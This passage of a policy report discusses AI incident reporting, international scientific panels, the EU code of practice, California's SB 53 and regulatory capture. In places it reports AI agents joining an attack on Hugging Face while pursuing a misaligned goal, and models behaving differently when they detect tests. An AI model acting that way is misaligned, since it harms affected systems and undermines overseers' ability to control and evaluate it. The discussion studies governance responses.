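If California's 15-day limit had applied, OpenAI would have had to report by 27 August, two weeks before it sent the email. New York's 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 15 August, when the breach was already eight weeks old. The report would also have gone to an office in Sacramento or New York that had no duty to tell the Australian government.

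Australia's government was slow too. It took nine days to get OpenAI's notice to the people responsible for a national response, so a faster notice would have been of limited use. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks and did not recognise early on that this incident raised wider questions.

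On 10 November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. The review recommends only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date, although headlines such as The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) suggested that mandatory reporting was settled. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese has promised a regulator that can impose "significant penalties".

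Another recommendation addresses the fear of lawsuits. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) describes a proposal to protect companies that disclose incidents and near misses. The proposal is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which restrict what officials may do with information companies give them about cyberattacks. The review also raises the possibility of making it a crime to fail to prevent harm by an AI model. The two ideas can work together if the protection covers what a company discloses but not the failure that led to the incident. Without that distinction, a company could escape punishment by reporting its own negligence, or could decide it was safer not to report.

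A strict reporting deadline would have shortened Australia's 12-week wait between the breach and OpenAI's email by at most about four weeks, because OpenAI didn't record the incident until about eight weeks after the breach. To shorten those first eight weeks, the new law would have to require developers to monitor in real time what their agents do on other people's systems.

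## International scientific panels and shared research agendas

An incident report covers only one failure, so governments also need to know what many incidents, tests and studies show together. Most don't have the staff to work this out, and several international groups now try to do it for them. A small country without a testing institute may have few other sources of evidence.

### How research becomes advice

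Governments usually give a scientific advisory body its mandate, which sets the subject and may rule some topics out. A small group of experts then reads the published research and writes a draft. Reviewers comment, and the experts decide which comments to accept. In some bodies, governments must approve the final text.

The best-known model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Oweke explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments help choose the IPCC's questions, review its drafts and approve its summaries for policymakers. They approve those summaries line by line, so a government can't easily disown a sentence later. The process is slow, and governments can press for weaker wording. IPCC authors also use a fixed scale for uncertainty, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%, so readers can see where the evidence is thin.

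None of the main AI bodies needs governments to approve its text.

| Body | Who chooses the experts | Who controls the text | Do governments approve it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Governments and observer organisations nominate authors; an elected bureau selects them | Scientists write the reports | Yes, line by line for the summary |
| International AI Safety Report | A chair leads the writers; governments nominate advisers | The chair and writers | No |
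| Singapore Consensus | The organisers of a conference | The writers, after comments from a steering committee and participants | No |
| UN scientific panel | The Secretary-General recommends members; the General Assembly appoints them | The 40 members | No |
| EU scientific panel | The European Commission | The members | No, but the Commission decides whether to act on their advice |

### The International AI Safety Report

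Governments at the 2023 Bletchley summit asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The second edition of that account, the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), came out in February 2026. Yoshua Bengio chaired it and led more than 30 writers, none of whom lists a frontier developer as an employer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Quebec, supplied the secretariat.

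Outside specialists read early drafts. The full draft then went to the advisers nominated by governments, a group of senior researchers, and reviewers from industry and civil society. The industry reviewers came from 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The civil society list has about 30 organisations, mostly research institutes and policy groups. It has no trade union but includes NASSCOM, the Indian software industry's trade association.

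The writers accepted comments "where appropriate", so companies could correct mistakes about their products but had no veto. The IPCC publishes its reviewers' comments with the authors' replies. If Bengio's team did the same, readers could see what a company or a government's adviser objected to and why the writers disagreed.

According to its disclaimer, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any other contributor or any government that supported it, but the chair is responsible for all of it. This is normal for a joint survey of research, but it limits how governments can use the report. A minister can cite it as a careful summary by experts, but can't tell another government that it has already accepted the findings. However, no government could remove a finding it disliked.

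Bengio and colleagues distinguish stronger from weaker evidence in their summary, though they don't use a single scale of certainty. They call the use of AI for scams, blackmail and fake intimate images well documented, but warn that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are is limited. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Failing to rule out a danger is much weaker evidence than observing it. The Boston trial with 153 novices, published the same month, also left the question open.

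Advisers came from the EU, the OECD, the UN and 29 countries, including China, India, Kenya, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Kingdom, but not the United States. American scientists and companies contributed expertise, but the report has no link to the US government, which has the most power over the leading developers. For the governments and organizations that did take part, "backing" the report meant little more than nominating an adviser, and the disclaimer means that doing so does not commit them to its conclusions.

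### The Singapore Consensus

The Safety Report assesses evidence and makes no policy recommendations. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) identify the technical research they consider most needed worldwide. They drafted it from the Safety Report and other lists of priorities. More than 100 people from 13 countries discussed the draft in Singapore on 18 and 19 May, and Bengio and colleagues revised it several times to keep the points of broad agreement.

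The contributors included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and from their Chinese competitors Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei. The British, Japanese and South Korean testing institutes took part, but the list includes nobody from CAISI. Getting these people to agree was an achievement. The organisers made it easier by looking for research that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves, and by leaving out policy research.

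The agenda has four areas:

- Risk assessment covers better ways to measure what a model can do and how likely it is to cause harm, including when the model can tell that it is in a test.
- Development covers methods for specifying how a system should behave, building it, and checking that it meets the specification.
- Control covers ways to monitor a system in use and to intervene.
- Societal resilience covers preparation for failures that nobody prevented, such as faster software repairs and wider screening of DNA orders.

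The 2025 edition had only the first three areas. The new edition makes resilience a separate area because a year of growing misuse and malfunctions had shown that prevention was not enough. It also gives more attention to open-weight models and to AI that can undermine human oversight. A new companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its task requires.

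The Consensus selects priorities but doesn't rank them, although people often describe it as a ranking. It names urgent work on cyberattacks, biological weapons, child safety, mental health, agents in the economy, open-weight models and loss of control. It doesn't help a funder with money for only two of the seven choose among them. Ranking them would probably have prevented agreement, because the participants' employers and governments worry about different things.

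A technical research agenda can do little about a company that doesn't use the methods it already has. The writers acknowledge that research is not always what is missing. On AI-made images of child sexual abuse, they say the science is comparatively mature and the main obstacle is getting developers to adopt common standards. They also write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

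### The UN's panel of 40

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has a broader subject and a more formal mandate. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created it in August 2025, without a vote. Members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. They produce a yearly report and shorter "thematic briefs" when they see a need. They may inform policy but not prescribe it, and they may not cover military AI.

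*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* says that three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates before Guterres proposed 40 names. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that the United States and Paraguay voted against it, while China, Russia and America's European allies voted in favour. Two of the members are American, though the US opposed the list. The panel elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, as its co-chairs.

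Governments agreed more readily on protecting the panel from technology companies than from government influence. Oweke, who represented developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes that those countries wanted governments to have a modest role in guiding the panel, and that richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The resulting panel is unusually free and has few rules. Its founding resolution doesn't say how the panel should review drafts or settle disputes. Oweke also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies, which is a lot for a body meant to be independent of them.

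The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued its *Preliminary Report* in July, after about three months of work. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. This disclosure is honest, but readers can't tell whether one member or 15 doubted a particular sentence. Before the panel existed, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested letting a separate advisory council review the report and add footnotes. Critics could then record objections without deleting the text they object to, and the panel's scientists could use footnotes in the same way.

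The report is most useful where the members admit what they don't know. They say that science can't yet tell whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. They count more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, from laws to company pledges, and find little evidence of how well these work in practice. They also say the extent of the risk of biological attacks by private groups is still poorly understood. The Singapore document, from the same month, warned that a major AI-enabled attack might be possible within months or years. The two statements are compatible, but a minister would get a different impression depending on which one they read.

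The panel published its first thematic brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), on 21 September, ten weeks after the last significant attack on Hugging Face. The brief's main conclusion is that a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together in a real system. The panel didn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It added that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. A full report is due in 2027.

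### The EU's panel and its alerts

The EU's AI Act provides for another panel, with a narrower job and more direct influence on regulation. The European Commission selects up to 60 experts for two-year terms, and they must be independent of AI providers. They advise the EU's AI Office on which general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", meaning risk large enough to affect the whole EU market, and help develop methods for testing models.

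If the experts suspect that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level, they can send the Commission a "qualified alert" with their reasons. The Commission can then demand documents from the developer or evaluate the model, and it can fine a developer that refuses. The experts can also ask the Commission to request information they need for their work.

The UN panel has no such route, because its founding resolution gives it no right to a company's documents or models. But the EU panel's influence depends on the Commission, which can decline to act, and much of the panel's work is advice to officials that the public may never read. The independence rule also shrinks the pool of qualified experts, as a similar rule would for METR.

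### Where the climate comparison fails

Critics and supporters quickly called the UN panel an "IPCC for AI", according to Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025). The two panels have a similar basic purpose, but the evidence they work with is different.

An IPCC assessment cycle takes six to seven years. The UN panel cites a study that found the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months. Even at the slower rate, six years would bring more than ten doublings, or a thousandfold increase. That trend may not last, but even a yearly report can quickly go out of date. The 2026 Safety Report appeared two months before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so the report's chapter on cyberattacks soon needed an update. Thematic briefs are a sensible response, although Oweke points out that they get less scientific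 scrutiny than the annual report.

A harder problem is that AI companies control much of the evidence. Climate scientists can use public weather stations and satellites, and anyone can check their measurements. But for its brief on the Hugging Face attack, the UN panel relied on the two companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research, according to its summary of *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. OpenAI had limited what METR could examine, and forty independent experts can't fill the gaps by reading the same documents. Governments could help by giving the panel their own testing institutes' findings, in confidence where necessary.

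AI models are also hard to measure because, unlike glaciers, they may behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so some published results may be wrong in ways that adding reviewers would not reveal.

Government approval might still be worth seeking for a few central findings. This would slow the panel down, and the United States might block approval altogether. But governments that had agreed on even one page, for example on what counts as loss of control, would find it harder to dispute the basic facts after the next incident.

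### Has any of this advice changed anything?

The Safety Report avoids policy recommendations and the UN panel's mandate forbids it from prescribing policy, so it is hard to trace the effect of either on laws or budgets.

The UN panel itself is the clearest example of governments adopting expert advice. An earlier UN advisory body recommended a scientific panel and a global dialogue in September 2024. AEI's *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025) recounts that governments included both in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement, that same month, and that the General Assembly set them up 11 months later. That is fast for the UN, but the result was another source of advice. California is a better example of expert advice informing law, because its legislators drew on a state expert group when they wrote SB 53.

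The case that companies have been affected is weaker. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. Most of them had already promised to do so at Seoul, before the first full Safety Report came out, so the promise explains the frameworks better than the report does. In Singapore, companies seem to have influenced the text at least as much as it has influenced them, since the companion report on agents draws on developers' accounts of their own leading practices.

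The Singapore group hopes its agenda will guide research funding, and it would be easy to check whether it does if funders named the priority that each grant addresses. A future edition could then list the money spent on each priority, including those that received none. Otherwise, a funder can praise the agenda without changing what it funds.

The panels' most visible influence so far is on each other. The Singapore agenda draws partly on the Safety Report. The UN panel cites the report repeatedly and adopts its central idea, the "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act on weak evidence or wait until it may be too late. The three efforts also share people. Bengio chairs the Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and sits on the Singapore steering committee, and he chaired one of the groups that drafted the EU's code of practice. Three other members of the Singapore committee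 and two other members of the UN panel are senior advisers to the Safety Report. These ties spread good ideas quickly, but they also mean that agreement among the three documents should not be counted as three independent confirmations.

### Too much catastrophe?

In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue that the UN panel chose the wrong subject for its first brief and misread it. Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed the panel. They say the attack on Hugging Face was an ordinary failure of security and oversight. OpenAI gave its agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced few limits. In their view, calling the result a loss of control shifts the blame from the company to the model, even though existing liability law already gives governments grounds to act. They also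 object to describing agents as "willingly" taking a risk, because a model's text doesn't show that it has intentions.

They are right about the panel's emphasis. The panel says the immediate lesson is that somebody overlooked basic cybersecurity, then treats the agents' goals as the graver concern. But a company can be liable for a system it doesn't fully control, and not understanding the system could strengthen the case against it. Liability also mostly takes effect after the damage is done. A court can make OpenAI pay Hugging Face, but engineers would still need to know why the agents joined the attack.

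The panel's work as a whole is more balanced than the first brief suggests. The *Preliminary Report* covers seven areas, including jobs, human rights, child safety and the environment. In one of its examples, machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides". In November the panel published a brief on how countries can build their own AI capacity, according to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*.

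The charge applies more to the Safety Report, because its 2026 edition dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. But only about eight of its roughly 50 pages on risk cover loss of control, while 12 cover jobs and human autonomy. Bengio says the narrower scope complements the UN panel's work. This division of labour is reasonable as long as the UN panel keeps covering what the Safety Report has left out. The panel has said it plans briefs on child safety and the environment.

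### Whose experts?

Envoy Magazine's *The Illusion of Inclusion* claims that more than two thirds of the UN panel's members come from the Global North or hold dual nationality. The nationalities on the panel's own list don't by themselves support this. By a common definition, 21 of the 40 members are from the Global South, including eight from African countries, though the 21 also include members from wealthy Singapore and the United Arab Emirates. The list gives only one nationality for each member, so it doesn't show who holds dual nationality. It also omits where members work, and some listed under poorer countries have built their careers at American universities, among them Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal, who teaches at Princeton. These members may know conditions in both countries well, but they don't face the shortages of computing power and data that a researcher in Dakar does.

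The other two groups are less representative. The Singapore steering committee is split fairly evenly between North America and Asia, with nobody from an African or Latin American institution. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda nominated advisers to the Safety Report, but only one of the writers who name an institution works for an organisation based outside Europe and North America, Concordia AI in Beijing. Although advisers can correct a draft, the writers decide what it covers. If Bengio's team wants the next edition to reflect how AI fails in Tigrinya as well as in English, it should hire some writers who work where people speak it.

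## Writing codes, standards and laws, and who is heard

Unlike scientific panels, which can only advise, laws can force a company to act. But legislators can't specify every test an AI developer should run, so they often leave the details to a code of practice or technical standard. Developers know the most about those details, but they also gain the most from loose wording. Academics and civil society organisations can press for stricter wording, but only if they can afford to take part.

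### How the EU wrote its code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, but gives little detail on how. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out ways to do this. Signing is voluntary, and a company that follows the code can use it to show it is obeying the Act.

The call for participants went out in July 2024, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. In September the European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to chair four working groups on transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports over 1,000 contributors, including developers, small businesses, academics, copyright holders and civil society organisations.

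The chairs wrote a draft, collected comments, discussed the main disputes in meetings and then wrote the next one. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text on 10 July 2025. Participants could comment but not vote, so the 13 experts decided what went in. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that the code was adequate.

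The pace favoured organisations with staff to spare. In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs asked for comments by 30 March, 19 days after publication. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to a long technical draft the same day, while a disability charity may have one person who follows AI part of the time. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that some participants praised the process as open but found its speed and the technical knowledge it required to be barriers.

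### Separate meetings with the companies

The chairs also held workshops just for the companies that develop the models. Drawing on interviews and lobbying papers, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting and had weakened the rules (Euronews, 2025). CADE's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* reports that civil society groups could often do little more than react with emojis on an online platform. Nemitz and Oueslati complained in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (June 2025) that the Commission was giving a few American companies privileged access in the last stage of drafting.

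The two campaign groups exist to expose corporate lobbying, so they were likely to look for it. They have good evidence that access was unequal, but it doesn't show which sentences the companies changed. There was also a sensible reason for separate meetings, since a developer won't describe the weak points of its safeguards to 1,000 people, some of whom work for its competitors.

The Commission could still have published a summary of each meeting and the papers that companies submitted. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential lobbying paper, which the public knows about because Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quoted it. Germany is more open. Its parliament's lobby register publishes papers that lobbyists submit, so anyone can compare what they asked for with what they got.

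### How one safety measure changed

Soder and Oueslati (2025) write in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* that external assessment of models before release was the most contentious measure throughout the drafting. The AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing, but the third draft made external assessment the default.

Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI code out finally* notes that industry bodies called the rule "burdensome". An unsigned paper in the German register, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, asked the chairs to encourage outside assessment without requiring it. Soder and Oueslati wanted outside assessment to stay compulsory, pointing out that the EU already requires outside checks of syringes and boilers.

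| Text | When outsiders would assess a model before release |
|---|---|
| Third draft, March 2025 | Always, unless the company could show that the model was safe enough |
| The unsigned industry paper | Only as encouragement, where the model adds new risks, the company lacks the expertise to assess them and it can find a qualified assessor |
| Soder and Oueslati | Always, unless a four-week search finds no qualified assessor |
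| Final text, July 2025 | Always, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one already assessed, or an early search (such as a public call lasting 20 business days) finds no qualified evaluator |

The industry paper's conditions would have made outside assessment optional in practice, because a leading developer would rarely admit that it lacked expertise. The chairs didn't accept these conditions, but they did narrow the measure. The final text requires outsiders to test the model but not to assess its systemic risks as a whole. Twenty business days are four weeks, the period Soder and Oueslati had proposed. They may have persuaded the chairs, though four weeks is also an obvious choice.

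Signatories to the final code also commit not to retaliate, legally or technically, against outside evaluators who test responsibly and publish their findings. This gives evaluators much of the safe harbour that researchers asked for in 2024. But companies still choose their own evaluators, so they can avoid the toughest ones.

The industry paper asked to remove near misses from the incidents that companies had to report, and the final text contains no separate duty to report them. But the chairs rejected its request to drop harmful manipulation from the list of compulsory risks.

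Human rights groups lost more between drafts. The second draft's list of risks that developers must assess included large-scale illegal discrimination, but the chairs moved it to an optional list in the third. They argued that other laws, such as the EU's data protection rules, dealt with such risks better. CDT replied in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that those laws do not cover the risks from general-purpose models. Seven members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested that assessing risks to rights and democracy was "suddenly entirely voluntary", according to Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

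Under the final text, companies should consider fundamental rights when they look for risks, but they must do a full assessment in every case for only four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The government testing institutes have similar priorities, so neither the code nor the institutes ensure that anyone tests a new model for discrimination before its release.

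### Who signed, and how the EU enforces the rules

The first 26 signatories of the European Commission's AI code included Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and France's Mistral AI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). No Chinese developer was among them. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Meta refused to sign the code, but it still has to obey the Act and prove its compliance in some other way. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* explains that the code creates no new legal duties. Signing does make a company's relationship with the regulator easier. The Commission concentrates on whether signatories follow the code, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, expected them to face less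 scrutiny and smaller fines.

For the first year the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these models, could only receive information and hold what the Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to demand documents, obtain access to models, require corrective measures and impose fines. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* adds that the office can commission independent evaluations with access to source code, whereas METR had no comparable power when it investigated OpenAI.

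A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office would maintain a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, complained of Europe's silence after the attack on Hugging Face. Dialogue is a reasonable start for a regulator that needs technical information, but the AI Office could at least say publicly whether it thinks the AI Act covers models used only inside a company, because every developer with unreleased models needs to know.

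### From an expert group to a law in California

California's elected legislators drew on advice from academics when they wrote SB 53, an AI safety law. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024 and asked three experts to lead a working group on frontier models. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and finished the report in June. Senator Scott Wiener, who had written the vetoed bill, used the group's work to expand the new one, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

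| What the working group recommended | What SB 53 does |
|---|---|
| Companies should publish their safety practices and test results | Requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report with each new model |
| Outsiders should evaluate models, with a safe harbour for researchers | Requires large developers to describe their use of outside evaluators, but not to use any; contains no safe harbour |
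| Developers should report harmful incidents to the state | Creates a duty to report the most serious ones, and a channel for reports from the public |
| The law should protect whistleblowers | Protects some employees |
| Computing power alone should not decide which companies the law covers | Combines a computing threshold with annual revenue above $500 million for the strictest duties, and orders a yearly review of the definitions |

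The recommendations that burdened companies least fared best. Most large developers had already published safety frameworks, so the duty to publish one changed little for them, although it is now harder to withdraw one. Outside evaluation would have cost more and could have produced embarrassing results. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

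OpenAI asked Governor Newsom in August 2025 to treat companies that had signed the EU code as complying with California's rules. This would have avoided duplicate paperwork, but it would also have let a European code that Californian voters had no say in replace a state law. The legislature didn't add the exemption. Anthropic supported the California bill. Fines under the California law are capped at $1 million per violation, which is small by European standards.

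The working group was smaller than the European one, and because three named people led it, it was easier to hold responsible for its advice. It had industry ties. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047 and runs an AI company, World Labs, whose investors include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But the group recommended outside evaluation and incident reporting, which many technology investors had fought, so these ties don't seem to have decided its conclusions.

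### Standards committees

Under the AI Act, the code is a stopgap until European standards bodies publish formal standards. These are detailed technical documents on matters such as how to manage risk or keep records. If the EU recognises a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the matching part of the law. The technical committee that writes the standard can therefore largely decide what a vague legal phrase means.

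The main European committee for AI belongs to two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC. National bodies, such as Germany's DIN, send experts to its working groups, which argue over the text until they reach broad agreement. The national bodies then vote on it. European committees often adapt standards from the international organisations ISO and IEC, which work in a similar way.

These rules treat every country alike, but the experts are volunteers whose employers pay for their time and travel. Writing a standard can take years of online meetings and longer ones in different cities. An expert who misses two meetings may find that the others have already settled the wording. A charity with six employees would lose a sixth of its staff by sending one full-time, while a company with 50,000 can easily afford to send someone to every working group.

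Large firms can benefit from this without doing anything improper. Their engineers often know the subject best and do most of the drafting, and they naturally write down what their own companies already do. Smaller firms may then have to copy a large firm's procedures, which costs them much more relative to their size.

The EU pays some consumer groups and trade unions to take part in European standards work. They can attend and comment, but only the national bodies vote. More money would help, and so would meetings grouped into fewer weeks, with an online option for every decision. These changes might slow a committee that has already missed its original target of April 2025, but a standard that few outsiders have examined is more likely to need rewriting.

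### Regulatory capture

Unequal access can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules or regulators come to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. This can happen without bribery. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how officials who recognise their own ignorance seek help from experts supplied by companies with a stake in the advice. Capture is more likely where technology changes quickly, companies know much more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources, all of which are true of frontier AI.

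Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* and counted how many interviews mentioned each channel of influence.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 | How it can work |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies influence which problems officials discuss |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies lobby officials directly |
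| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence research through funding and jobs |
| Information management | 9 | Companies control what officials learn about their products |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Officials defer to people with prestige |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies influence press coverage |

The experts worried mainly about having no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that focuses on some goals and neglects others. The European code gives some support to the last worry, since its compulsory list includes weapons and cyberattacks but not discrimination.

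Interviews like these can show which channels informed people notice, but they can't prove that a channel changed a rule. Fifteen mentions of agenda-setting don't show that it is twice as powerful as media capture, which may be harder to see. Seventeen people are too few to represent the field, and those already worried about capture may have been more willing to talk about it. To show that influence worked, researchers would need to know what the rule would have been without it. Comparing drafts with lobbying papers gets closer to that, but a chair may accept a company's suggestion because it is right.

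*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) disputes a common version of the capture theory, in which large firms seek strict rules to keep out small rivals, noting that technology companies have rarely lobbied for such barriers in recent decades. It also predicts that many other groups threatened by AI will put pressure on an AI regulator, including lawyers, universities, media companies and the healthcare industry. This warning is useful, because a rule that keeps AI out of legal work could protect lawyers' incomes more than their clients. But AI companies are still a danger to a regulator, since they can capture it by keeping the rules weak.

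Regulators can't solve the problem by shutting developers out either. The unsigned industry paper includes some practical objections that an outsider could easily have missed. One measure in the third draft would have required companies to describe a model's expected abilities and risks within four weeks of first notifying the EU about it. Companies would usually still have been training the model then, so the description would have been partly guesswork. Another measure called for tests in languages that a company didn't claim to support, although good tests didn't exist for many of them.

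The first objection is strong, but the second is weaker because people will use a model in Maltese whether or not its developer advertises support for the language. A regulator needs enough technical staff to tell strong objections from weak ones, because otherwise it can only accept what the company says or ignore it.

### Seats without votes

Civil society organisations can usually give their views but not make the decisions. Taking part can still be worthwhile if companies respond. Access Now, a digital rights group, left the Partnership on AI in October 2020 because it had seen too little response. It said it had learned from the other members and the Partnership's research, but had found no sign that membership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society regularly. It also wanted a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance, but the Partnership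 as a whole did not support one.

The Partnership had more than 100 members with different aims, so it could hardly have adopted Access Now's position without losing some of the companies. It also could not make members follow its advice. Access Now gave up the chance to argue with the companies in private when it left, but if it had stayed, it would have helped them appear to be listening to their critics. Staff time probably mattered too, because Access Now was a small group and the same people could be lobbying legislators, who vote on laws.

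A vote isn't always the right remedy. The Partnership could instead have required each company to reply in writing to a formal recommendation within, say, 90 days, and the European chairs could have published their reasons for rejecting the main proposals.

### OpenAI's subpoenas to non-profits

In 2025 OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode, the Midas Project and the Future of Life Institute. It demanded documents from them as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit over its plan to change from non-profit control to a more commercial structure.

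Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home in August, while Encode was campaigning for SB 53. He said OpenAI asked for his private messages with Californian legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using Musk's lawsuit to intimidate its critics. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said his group could not get insurance after it received a subpoena.

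OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, replied that Encode had entered the dispute by filing a legal brief supporting part of Musk's case. He said OpenAI wanted to know who funded the groups and whether they were coordinating with Musk, who owns a rival AI company. He added that such subpoenas are normal in a lawsuit. Encode and the Midas Project said Musk did not fund them.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask about money from Musk, who had given one of the groups, the Future of Life Institute, $10 million in 2015. But a group can answer that question with a list of donors or a sworn statement. OpenAI didn't need a lawyer's correspondence about a state bill to find out who paid him. Whatever the company intended, the burden was uneven, because OpenAI has a large legal department, while a non-profit with a few employees may spend weeks on a single subpoena. Other small groups will have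 noticed that before deciding whether to criticise the company.

### Who pays the NGOs

Many AI safety groups depend on a handful of donors, some of whom have owned stakes in AI companies. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds many safety organisations, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. He also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which gave Anthropic the highest grade of any company in its 2026 index.

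Other evaluators have also ranked Anthropic near the top, so Tallinn's investment is not needed to explain the grade. Still, the index should show the connection next to the grade. Concentrated funding probably has its larger effect on which groups exist. If two or three donors consider catastrophic risk the most important problem, organisations that study it will grow faster than those that study unfair hiring software, even if no donor ever asks for changes to what they write.

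NGOs can't easily refuse this money, because few others offer any. Governments could fund civil society groups to comment on AI rules, as the EU does for consumer groups in standards work, but those groups would then have a reason to soften their criticism of governments. A mixture of funders is safer than any single kind. An NGO could also publish what share of its income comes from its largest donor and what holdings that donor has in AI companies.

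### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI companies and their executives also try to influence who writes the laws. In the United States they can give unlimited sums to super PACs, committees that spend for or against candidates but may not coordinate with them. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $72.3 million on the 2026 congressional elections up to 6 November, with $27.9 million coming from groups favouring light regulation and $44.4 million from groups wanting stricter rules. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports a different total, $79 million across 68 seats.

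| Network | Who pays | What it wants | General-election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna ($25 million) | Light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws | Lost its three main competitive races; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and some of its researchers, among others | Binding rules for frontier developers | Its Democrats won; most of its Republicans lost |
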